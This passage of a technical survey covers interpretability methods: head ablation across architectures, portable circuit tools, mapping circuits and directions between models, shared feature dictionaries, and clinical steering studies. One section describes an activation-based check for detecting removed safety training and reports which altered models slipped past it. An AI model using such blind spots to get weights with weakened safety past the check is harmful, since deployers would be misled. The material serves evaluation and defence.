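| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 20.0% |

The grouped-query models now include both the highest and the lowest results, and only one multi-head model remains, so the data do not show a difference between the two designs. The two studies gave consistent results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model that had heads removed in both. It had the most influential single head of the six models here, and in Venkatesh's name task, removing one head made it rank the wrong name above the right one.

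The studies also used different measures. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be removed to destroy most of a model's performance on simple tasks with one-token answers. Usama and Chang measured how often removing one head changed the answer to a reasoning question. If a model's top two answers are almost equally likely, a small disturbance can change which one it gives, even if no head is especially important. Usama and Chang may also have missed the most important head, because they tested only three depths.

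Taking the highest result from many heads on only 30 questions adds further uncertainty. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 query heads per layer, or 72 across three layers. If removing any one of them changed 7% of answers on average, and the results for different heads were independent, at least one head would reach 20% by chance about two times in three. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence that this model has an influential head.

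It is still unknown whether grouped-query attention makes a model depend on fewer heads. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without it, which is the right experiment. Each model would have to be trained several times, because heads also vary between training runs. A cheaper but weaker test would be to compare the first-generation Gemma models, since the 2B model uses multi-query attention and the 7B model uses multi-head attention. They share much of their design, but any difference in the number of heads they depend on could still be due to size.

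### Models with other architectures

Many current language models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Barez and colleagues give examples with between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and note that disturbing one layer can change which experts are used in later layers. The measured damage then includes both the loss of information and the effect of sending tokens to different experts.

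A tester can partly separate these effects by running the experiment twice, once normally and once with the router's original choices held fixed. She should also record which experts her test inputs activate, because silencing an expert that the router never selected will not change the test results, even though a rare kind of input might depend on that expert completely.

State-space models such as Mamba have no ordinary attention heads. They carry information forward in a hidden state, which they update at each token. Barez and colleagues list several open questions about these models, including how the state stores information and how to trace a cause through successive updates. A disturbance at one token can persist in the state and affect everything after it, which makes testing difficult. Testers can still remove whole blocks and compare the damage with a control, but a finding about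 a particular attention head may have no direct equivalent.

Diffusion models start from noise or incomplete text and improve the whole output over many steps. Some use transformers, so a tester may be able to silence their attention heads in the usual way. However, a diffusion model that generates text may fill in several positions at once, so there is often no single next-token score for measuring the damage. The tester has to define a score for the finished output and decide whether to silence a head at every step or only some.

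Convolutional networks are more encouraging, since research on circuits began with them. Barez and colleagues suggest that circuits in convolutional networks might separate more naturally than those in transformers, because each convolution works on a small region of the image. There are still few large studies of modern convolutional networks, though.

### Planning a comparison between models

It is best to change as little as possible at a time, so that if a finding fails to recur, it is easier to tell why. After refits, the closest comparison is another size from the same family, which usually shares most of the design and training recipe. A model from another family has different training data, a different vocabulary and often a different attention design, so a failure there has many possible causes.

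Suppose a bank has found that four attention heads in the middle layers of its fraud classifier combine the payment amount with the customer's history. Before testing a larger version of the model, the analyst should write down what would count as the same finding. She might require a small group of heads that attend to both the amount and the history, and whose removal lowers fraud detection far more than removing random heads does. She can start with heads at a similar relative depth, but should search the other layers before deciding that the mechanism is absent.

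She should also plot damage against the share of query heads removed, which makes the curves easier to compare across models. Removing ten heads from a model with 144 is a much larger disturbance than removing ten from a model with 1,024. For grouped-query models, she should state whether she silenced single query heads or whole groups. On each model, she should repeat the main removal on an unrelated task to check for general damage.

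Three sizes of one family share a developer, a design and usually much of their training data, so they don't count as three independent confirmations. If the finding recurs in three separate families, it could still fail in up to 63% of others, by the same calculation as for three refits. That limit holds only if the analyst chose the families at random, but most analysts use whichever models are open and small enough to run.

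## Reusing tools, probes and circuits across models

Findings often fail to carry over between models, so a tester usually has to repeat much of the analysis on each new one. Software that works across models can reduce this work. Learned maps may reduce it further by translating a circuit or direction found in one model into its counterpart in another.

### The argument over common tools

The simplest reason to use common tools is that they save engineering work. Suppose a hospital wants to run four tests of model internals on models from three families. If its engineers write separate code for every combination, they must write and check twelve programs. With a common interface, they need three adapters and four tests.

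Common tools also make results easier to compare. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that research groups tend to publish separate code with each paper, and that each group's code hard-codes its own kind of ablation. Two faithfulness scores may then differ because of the code rather than the models. An outside auditor can also repeat a test more easily if it runs on public software, since she needs only the model, the data and the settings.

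The best argument against using common tools across models is that the same operation can mean different things in different models while the software still returns a plausible number. "Remove a head" may silence one query head in Pythia and six in Qwen2.5. "Neuron" is also ambiguous. In the CircuitKIT software that Seth and colleagues describe, an MLP neuron is by default one dimension of the vector that the MLP reads from or writes to the residual stream, but a setting changes it to one dimension of the MLP's expanded vector. An auditor could easily put both kinds in one table as if they were the same unit.

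A common interface also makes people more likely to study the parts it names. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers, and these are harder to find with a tool organised by layer.

These are good reasons to record exactly what a tool changed, but not to write new code for each model. An engineer who writes her own code still has to decide whether a group of query heads counts as one part or six. A tester can reasonably use common tools if she reports which vector she disturbed and how many parts she counted in each model.

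### What makes a tool portable

A portable tool needs to use the same name for the same place in every model. Most researchers load models through the Hugging Face Transformers library, where the list of layers is called `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so the tool has to map both to one name.

It also needs hooks that read and change activations correctly at those places. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how such hooks can fail. Layers in Qwen and Llama used to return a tuple, a kind of list whose first item held the activations. From version 4.54 of the library, they returned the activations directly. Code that still took the first item could get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch. An ablation would then silence neurons for only that prompt, without any error message, and the model would look robust.

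Tokenisers cause subtler problems. Many vocabularies have different tokens for "London" with and without a preceding space, so a tool that tracks only one may miss part of the answer's probability. EAP and its variants subtract activations position by position, which requires the original and counterfactual prompts to have the same number of tokens. CircuitKIT discarded 69 of the 334 pairs in one dataset because the two prompts had different numbers of Qwen2.5 tokens. Different pairs could be mismatched under another model family's tokeniser, so a tester comparing families should keep only the pairs whose lengths match under every tokeniser.

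Finally, the tool needs a shared metric. A drop of 2 in logit difference may be most of one model's original difference but a small part of another's. Faithfulness avoids this problem by dividing by the full model's change. The *SYNAPSE* pipeline's hooks, rankings and F1 scores worked on several BERT-type models, but its damage curves show that code can run on a new model without giving informative results.

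Three libraries handle access in different ways. The comparison below follows Dumas, who wrote the third of them.

| Library | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Rebuilds each architecture in its own code | The same names and hooks everywhere | Someone has to adapt each architecture by hand, and results may differ slightly from the original model's |
| NNsight | Runs the original Hugging Face code and intervenes in it | Exact behaviour, and any architecture in the library | Names differ between models, and library updates can break experiments |
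| nnterp | Adds common names and tests to NNsight | Exact behaviour with common names | Covers fewer models and fewer access points |

When a user loads a model, nnterp checks that outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers has effects only where it should. Dumas reports that these checks caught the tuple problem on the first day. The *SYNAPSE* protocol doesn't check that interventions change the output.

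Dumas lists BERT-type models and access to the MLP's expanded vector as future work. Someone testing the malware classifiers would therefore have had to use NNsight directly or write their own hooks.

### CircuitKIT on six families

CircuitKIT builds on TransformerLens and adds thirteen methods for finding circuits, six checks on the result, and a common file format. A tester can save circuits found by different methods and run the same checks on all of them.

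| Check | What the software does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Moves everything outside the circuit towards its activations on the counterfactual | The model keeps its original preference |
| Ablation | Sets everything outside the circuit to zero or to an average | The circuit still produces the behaviour |
| Stability | Repeats the search on new samples | The circuits share most of their parts |
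| Robustness | Rewords prompts, adds irrelevant sentences or tries other counterfactuals | The patching score barely changes |
| Baselines | Compares the circuit with random ones and with ones chosen by the size of their weights | The circuit scores higher |
| Generalisation | Tests the circuit on a related task | The score stays high |

Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits in one model from each of six families, on both the sentences about Mary and John and the completion of years. Each search used 256 examples and took between 86 seconds (GPT-2, years) and 366 seconds (Phi-2, Mary and John). To switch models, they changed only the model's name in the code.

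| Model | Names: patching | Names: ablation | Names: stability | Years: patching | Years: ablation | Years: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
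| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Seth and colleagues' runs are good evidence that EAP-IG transfers across models. It worked quickly on models with quite different designs, including two with grouped-query attention, and gave similar circuits when the researchers drew new samples.

The scores are less impressive than they look because each circuit kept about 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, for example 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Two random selections of that size would share 49% of the model's parts and together cover 91%, giving a Jaccard index of 0.54. The measured stability of 0.80 to 0.92 is clearly higher, but the right baseline is 0.54 rather than zero. High patching scores are also easier to reach when a circuit leaves out only 30% of the parts. On names, Gemma's circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size.

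The runs provide almost no evidence about whether findings transfer, because Seth and colleagues did not compare the circuits between model families. Llama and Qwen might solve the names task with heads in the same roles or in quite different ways, and the table would look the same in either case. The table also doesn't show that Gemma relies on more of its parts than Phi-2 does, because setting activations to zero may push Gemma further from its normal states. For these runs, Seth and colleagues report patching, ablation, stability and baselines, but not robustness or generalisation, which bear most directly on whether a circuit holds beyond the prompts used to find it.

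Another experiment in the paper shows why similar scores are weak evidence of similar circuits. Earlier research had identified 15 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the names task. EAP-IG ranked 9 of them among its top 15 parts. Another method, contextual decomposition, ranked none of them in its top 15, yet its circuit scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation. The scored circuit contains 70% of the parts, so it may still include some of the known heads at lower ranks.

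CircuitKIT is less portable for changing a model's weights, because weight layouts differ between architectures. The software needs a separate entry for each model family for this, and the main entries cover Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The licence allows free use for research and audits but not commercial exploitation, so a security firm would need a separate agreement to build CircuitKIT into a product.

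### Mapping a circuit from a smaller model to a larger one

Even with common software, the tester has to search each model from scratch. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* by learning a map from the parts of a small model to those of a larger one. Their main example goes from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which has 528 heads and MLP blocks, to the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 700.

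1. Score every part of the small model on a task, using an attribution method. This gives a list of 528 scores, $s$.
2. Multiply the list by a matrix $W$ with 528 rows and 700 columns to predict a score for every part of the larger model.
3. Turn each predicted score into a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, which says how far to preserve part $j$.
4. Run the larger model on the counterfactual prompt and set each part to a mixture of its activation on the original prompt, $a_j$, and its activation in the current run, $a'_j$.
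5. Compare the output with the model's normal output on the original prompt, and adjust $W$ to bring them closer while preserving as little as possible.
6. After repeating this on many prompts, score the small model on a new task and use $W$ to rank the larger model's parts.

In symbols, with $\sigma$ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, steps 2 to 4 are

$$m = \sigma(sW), \qquad \tilde a_j = m_j a_j + (1 - m_j)\, a'_j$$

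Suppose the small model has two parts with scores of 2 and 1, and the larger model has three parts. If the rows of $W$ are (1, 0, −1) and (0, −2, −1), the predicted scores are 2, −2 and −3, and the values of $m$ are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.05. If the first part has an activation of 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, step 4 sets it to 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52. The other two parts stay close to their counterfactual values.

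To test $W$ on a new task, Shao and colleagues trained it on the remaining tasks of the MIB benchmark. They measured the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better here. A ranking scores 0.25 if its circuits recover nothing up to half the model's size and the curve then rises in a straight line to the full model. Untrained maps scored almost exactly that. These are averages over the tasks:

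| Models | Untrained map | Learned map, new task | Direct search in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the learned map beats a direct search of the larger model only because the direct search scored 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, no better than an untrained map. Without these two tasks, the direct search averages 0.44 and the learned map 0.41. The learned map was far behind where the direct search worked well, as in the 8B model and in Qwen.

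The paper's measure also overstates the map's success. It divides the map's score by the direct search's score. With the best version of the map, this gives 50% for the colour questions from Llama 1B to 8B and 28% from Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B, but an untrained map would get 23% in the Qwen case. Subtracting the untrained score before dividing gives 34% and 6%.

The controls do show that the Llama map from 1B to 3B learned a real relationship between the two models. Shuffling the small model's scores lowered the average from 0.44 to about 0.30, and shuffling the columns of $W$ lowered it to about 0.27. Matching parts by relative depth and type, without any learning, scored 0.25 on every task, so relative depth alone did not identify the right parts.

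A more flexible, nonlinear map raised the average to 0.50 when Shao and colleagues trained and tested it on the same task, but lowered it to 0.32 on new tasks.

A learned map also saves less work than expected, because every training step requires running the larger model. For the tests on new tasks, training used between about 31,000 and 65,000 prompts. By comparison, CircuitKIT searched the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 directly in about six minutes. A map could save time for someone who analyses dozens of tasks in one very large model, but the evidence for maps is weakest when the two models differ greatly in size, so searching the larger model directly is the better choice for now.

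### Mapping a direction between models

A direction in activation space is simpler to transfer between models than a circuit, because a tester can compare the two models' activations on the same inputs. Oozeer and others (2025) used learned maps to transfer safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to directions associated with harmful actions by models that can use external software.

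They give both models the same harmless inputs and record an activation vector from a chosen layer of each. They reduce the vectors to their first 256 principal components and fit a linear map from the small model's activations, $h_S$, to the larger model's, $h_R$:

$$h_R \approx W h_S + b$$

To carry over a direction $d$, the researchers compute $Wd$ and scale it to length 1. The constant $b$ cancels because a direction is a difference between activations. If two activations in the small model are $h_S$ and $h_S + d$, the predicted activations in the larger model differ by $(W(h_S + d) + b) - (W h_S + b) = Wd$. They then add or subtract the scaled direction while the larger model runs, and measure how its behaviour changes.

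Fitting a map between two models' activations is a practical way to look for the rotation that separates models with equivalent internals. But unless the map is a rotation, a probe has to be converted differently from a direction. Suppose the larger model stores the first of two coordinates at twice the scale, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(2x, y)$. The direction (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) computes $x + y$, and its weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same score in the larger model. Multiplying the weights by the map would instead give (2, 1) and a score of $4x + y$. To reuse a probe, a tester should therefore fit the map from the new model to the old one and run the old probe on the translated activations.

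Bonás and colleagues report that mapped directions worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one of their examples, from a 14-billion-parameter model, the mapped direction changed the decision in the same way as a direction estimated directly in that model.

The procedure still requires considerable work on the larger model, where the researchers trained probes to choose the layer and separately selected the strength of the intervention. The chosen layers were at different relative depths in the small and large models. For Llama, they were layer 26 of 32 in the small model and layer 78 of 80 in the large one, and for Ministral, layer 21 of 34 and layer 20 of 40. One of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B, produced only two harmful responses in the data used to choose its layer, so that choice is unreliable.

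The map can also lose part of the direction, because it discards anything outside the 256 components, and harmless inputs may vary very little along a direction that matters mainly for harmful ones. A tester should measure how much of the direction's length the map preserves, and run a few random directions through the same map as a control.

### One feature dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary of features for several models instead of translating one direction at a time. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by extending the SAE so that each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one numbered list of features.

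At each training step, the software picks one model at random and encodes its activations on some input. The decoders then use that one list to reconstruct every model's activations on the same input:

$$z = E_i(h_i), \qquad \hat h_j = D_j(z) \ \text{ for every model } j$$

If feature 40 is active when model A processes an image of stripes, it must also help reconstruct the activations of models B and C. After training, a tester who finds that feature 40 matters in A can look up its direction in the decoder for B and try silencing it there.

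Lindsey and others introduced a similar method, crosscoders, in 2024. A crosscoder computes the list from all the models' activations on an input together, whereas a universal SAE can compute it from one model's activations alone.

Features with the same number in two models may not mean the same thing. If one represents stripes in model A and the other represents zebras in model B, training could give them the same number because stripes and zebras often occur together. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects more broadly that these methods align features only by index number and keep a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so adding a model to the dictionary means training another pair. The related SPARC method makes the same features active in every model, which strengthens the match but could also force one where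 none exists.

Even ordinary SAEs vary between training runs, so a tester should retrain a shared dictionary before relying on any single match. The tester should also ablate the matched feature in each model to check whether that model's decision depends on it.

### A fixed check for altered safety training

Some audits don't need a map, because the tester can give many models the same inputs and calculate the same statistic. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes one such check from Google. The check looks for signs that someone has removed or weakened a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A company could use it before deploying an open model from an unfamiliar source.

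The check uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. For the main concept, each pair contains a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. The software records the activation at the last token, averages the harmful and harmless prompts separately, and takes the difference between the averages as a direction. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

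$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each group's mean and standard deviation. For example, means of 6 and 1 with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 give a separation of about 4.9. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on one data-centre GPU. The prompts and limits are the same for every model, but the software computes a new direction for each, so a direction fitted on one model doesn't have to work on another.

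Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Because he had set the limits using the same models, he also recalculated them with each model left out in turn, then classified that model. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14, or 71%. Always answering "pass" would have been right for seven. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

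| Misclassified model | Expected | Result | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Pass | Critical | 1.39 | 95% |
| Altered Llama 3.1 8B, first version | Warning | Critical | 3.33 | 93% |
| Altered Gemma 2 9B | Warning | Pass | 4.54 | 100% |
| Altered Llama 3.1 8B, second version | Critical | Pass | 5.45 | 97% |

The first two results are arguably better than the labels, since both models answered nearly every harmful request. The last two are dangerous misses.

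Across all 14 models, those with larger separation tended to answer a smaller share of 20 harmful requests (correlation −0.546), but separation accounted for only about 30% of the variation. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant. Most of the relationship comes from the gap between models with and without working safety training. Among the six instruction-tuned models that passed, the correlation was close to zero. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 1B had nearly equal separations, 4.66 and 4.55, but answered 5% and 57% of the harmful requests. The check may help spot some altered models, but it can't rank ordinary ones by safety.

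The separation estimates are uncertain. When Messenger resampled the prompt pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, and 62% of them included the passing threshold. The estimates also tend to be too high, because the software measures separation on the same prompts it used to choose the direction. Choosing the direction on half the pairs and measuring on the other half would reduce this bias, though 16 pairs are too few to split comfortably.

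A second stage compares a model with a trusted copy of it. It requires the cosine similarity between their directions to be above 0.8 and the separation to change by less than 20%. This could help when a cryptographic fingerprint can't, for example after an engineer has legitimately compressed the model to fewer bits. Compression changed the separation by at most 4.4% in the one model for which Messenger reports that figure.

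Messenger reports that the second stage catches the altered Gemma model. But at the layer the check selects, similarity was 0.83 and separation fell by about 15%, so the model would pass both limits. Its similarity falls below the limit only at other layers. Neither stage catches the second altered Llama model, whose separation stayed above 4.0 at every layer tested. Messenger concludes that a company should combine the check with tests of the model's behaviour. Even a short test would have caught that Llama model, which answered nearly all of the 20 harmful requests.

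## Acting on the results and reporting them

A tester who has found a weakness can reject the model, monitor it, try to repair it, or run further tests. To reject a model, she only has to show that it fails too often on realistic inputs, even if she doesn't understand why. A monitor has to catch errors on new data without too many false alarms, but it can use information that the model does not use. Repair is more demanding, because the tester has to change something that affects the output and count both the errors she removes and those she causes. A ranking too weak to support any of these decisions can still suggest what to test next.

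Several research teams tried to repair clinical language models in 2026, with very different results.

### Detecting missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied triage (deciding which patients need urgent attention) using 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these described a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these contained a hazard.

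Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose open model, read each case and wrote advice. Software then searched the advice for phrases such as "call 911" and "same day", and counted a hazard as detected if any appeared. By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms in the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

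Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. That figure has no clear meaning because it subtracts a detection rate from a ranking score, but the probe still does better in a fairer comparison. At its best layer, the probe misclassified 15 of the 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would still have detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

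It is less clear what the probe detected. Most hazards came from the physician and most harmless cases from the real messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. But the source can't explain the whole result. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 means that it ranked the harmless case above the hazard in about 660 of the 36,864 pairs. Even if all of those errors were in the physician-written half, the probe would still have ranked about 92% of the pairs there correctly.

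Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. The probe already scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, where activations mostly reflect individual words. A classifier that only counted words might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

The number of missed hazards is also uncertain. The model often advised staff to contact the patient's provider, but the scoring software searched for phrases such as "contact your provider". With a better list of phrases, detections rose from 65 to 105, or 73% of the hazards, so about 40 of the 79 errors that the researchers set out to correct were probably scoring errors.

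### Four attempts at correction

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting missed hazards while a model was running, without changing its weights:

- For concept steering, they used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. They set the 20 concepts most relevant to each hazard to chosen values.
- For SAE steering, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 14 of Qwen and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards.
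- For activation patching, they took the average activation on detected hazards, subtracted the average on missed ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22.
- For the "truthfulness separator vector", they did the same at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

The table gives the best result for each method, along with two random controls.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
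|---|---|---|
| Concept steering in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE steering in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts. Its best setting switched the hazard concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help. Setting 20 concept activations to zero changed 42 of 132 results, which is surprising because nearly all activations were already below 0.01. The researchers mention turning off random sampling only for the last two methods, so much of this change may be ordinary variation between runs.

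SAE steering changed none of the model's outputs, even when the researchers doubled the strength or used random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the software also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which should have altered at least a few words. The intervention may not have run, so a tester should check that it did before concluding that steering has no effect.

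The SAE was also poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, and it activated an average of 1,455 features per token, far too many for a sparse description.

The directions at layers 22 and 23 did help, but they are almost the same method applied to neighbouring layers. The better one raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, whereas improving the list of phrases had raised it to 105 without any change to the model. The researchers calculated each direction from the same hazards on which they tested it, so the gain would be smaller on new cases. They counted corrections and losses only among hazards, so steering may also have caused more false alarms in harmless cases without their being counted.

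The study is good evidence that being able to read a signal in a model's activations does not give engineers a way to correct the model's errors. It is much weaker evidence for the broader suggestion that steering a running model has fundamental limits, because one of the four methods may not have run and many of the errors may not have been errors at all.

### Using the probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag cases for human review, much as Google uses probes to monitor Gemini. This avoids having to repair the model, but the real messages included only 12 hazards, too few to show how well the approach would work. If the probe caught 11 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. If a small classifier detects hazards better than the language model's written advice does, a hospital should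 also ask whether it needs the language model for this decision.

A larger study gives reason for caution about such alarms. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained linear probes to grade, on a four-level scale, how well research supports a medical claim. The median AUROC across 22 open models was 0.718, while the grades the models gave when asked were no better than chance. The probes did not work better on larger models, and they worked worst on reasoning models.

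The signal for strength of evidence came largely from the claims' vocabulary and did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. A probe could still flag weakly supported claims with an AUROC of 0.692, which might help a reviewer decide which claims to check first, but it would miss too many to replace the review. The low scores also make it doubtful that such models represent the strength of the evidence in any useful sense, since a classifier can get much of the same signal from the words of the claim.

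### Removing shortcuts during training

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, instead used a method called CAST, which changes the activations during training so that the model's later layers can adapt. Their model predicted from a discharge note whether an intensive-care patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised records from one American hospital, and about 3.7% of them belonged to patients who died within that period.

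The researchers worried that models would rely on line breaks, section headings and the placeholders that replace patients' names. These can be associated with death in one collection of notes without saying anything about a patient's health. CAST tries to remove them in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of a clinical language model, using 200,000 notes.
2. Show another language model the ten passages on which each feature is most active, and ask whether the feature represents a formatting or anonymisation artefact.
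3. Repeat this labelling three times and select only the features that count as artefacts, and as unrelated to mortality, every time.
4. Train the later layers and the classifier while subtracting the selected features from the activations.

If $A$ is the set of selected features, $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{j \in A} z_j d_j$$

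For example, if $h$ is (3, 2) and an artefact feature has direction (1, 0) and activity 2, subtracting the feature's contribution leaves (1, 2) for the later layers. The rest of the activation stays the same, including information that the SAE failed to capture. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction would lose that information.

Mu and Chen tested CAST at layers 8 and 11 of two models, ClinicalBERT and the long-input Clinical-Longformer. Each cell below gives the result with ordinary training, then with CAST, using the simplest of the paper's SAE designs.

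| Model and layer | AUROC | F1, cut-off of 0.5 | F1, tuned cut-off | AUROC on older notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825, 0.843 | 0.255, 0.284 | 0.261, 0.270 | 0.803, 0.828 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832, 0.858 | 0.260, 0.296 | 0.294, 0.300 | 0.826, 0.842 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856, 0.852 | 0.203, 0.304 | 0.279, 0.309 | 0.850, 0.843 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867, 0.874 | 0.176, 0.279 | 0.329, 0.341 | 0.848, 0.853 |

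The large F1 gains for Longformer are mostly due to the cut-off. At layer 11, choosing a better cut-off on validation data raised the ordinary model's F1 from 0.176 to 0.329, and CAST added only 0.012 to that. None of the four gains at tuned cut-offs was statistically significant. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose significantly in three of the four settings and fell slightly in the other, Longformer at layer 8, so CAST seems to have improved the ranking of patients a little in most settings.

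One control suggests that the choice of features mattered. In ClinicalBERT, suppressing artefact features improved performance, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features reduced it. Another control, which deleted the visible artefacts from the notes before training, did almost as well as CAST at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT (AUROC 0.855 against 0.858). It did less well in the other settings, but it needs no SAE, so it makes sense for a tester to try it first.

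The last column comes from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same hospital. Mu and Chen say they don't consider this a test of distribution shift. The ordinary models lost no more than 0.022 in AUROC on the older notes, so CAST had little loss to prevent. The SAEs' training data also included 120,000 notes from MIMIC-III. The main reason to remove such shortcuts is to make models work better at hospitals with different forms and habits, and this experiment doesn't show whether CAST would do that.

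The study trained each model with only one random seed, so another run might select different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of SAE features recurred between seeds in a small model of patient records and advises treating individual features as illustrations.

CAST also lists the features that contributed most to a prediction, so that clinicians can review them. Many are plausible. For example, references to palliative care raised the predicted risk of death, and being able to walk independently lowered it. But the feature that raised the predicted risk most in the paper's longer list is described as a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is usually a reassuring finding. The feature may be a leftover shortcut, or its description may be poor. Clinicians should investigate entries like this.

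### Why the results differ

CAST lets the later layers learn to work without the artefact features, whereas Basu and colleagues changed activations in a finished model whose later layers had never learned to use the altered values. Removing a misleading signal is also easier than producing a missing response, because the engineer doesn't need to know exactly what the later layers require. Mu and Chen also trained their SAEs on far more data, about 410 million tokens compared with 62,662 for Basu and colleagues.

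The studies also measured success differently. Mu and Chen reported average performance over thousands of patients, but not how many individual errors CAST removed and caused. AUROC could rise slightly even if CAST caused many new errors. Basu and colleagues counted individual corrections, which is a stricter and more useful standard for a repair.

Researchers would need to test both approaches on the same task, with ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline, to compare them fairly. Fine-tuning Qwen on a few hundred labelled triage cases might correct more errors than any of the four steering methods, and Basu and colleagues recommend studying training-time changes next.

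### Steering towards a diagnosis

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*) ran another steering experiment on eleven Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They grouped MIMIC-IV discharge notes into 17 broad disease chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. For each chapter, they built a direction from the SAE features that were more active on its notes than on other notes. In the Qwen models, the directions kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over guessing when applied to questions from patients.

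The researchers then asked the models to choose the chapter of a patient's main diagnosis and added the correct chapter's direction to the activations. This raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by less than 2 in the Gemma models. In MedGemma-4B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B, the correct direction did no better than a random one, although the researchers conclude that all eleven models use these directions.

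The published prompt may also have confused the models. From the seventh option onwards, its ICD-9 code ranges are off by one chapter. For example, it gives circulatory disease the codes 460 to 519, which belong to respiratory disease.

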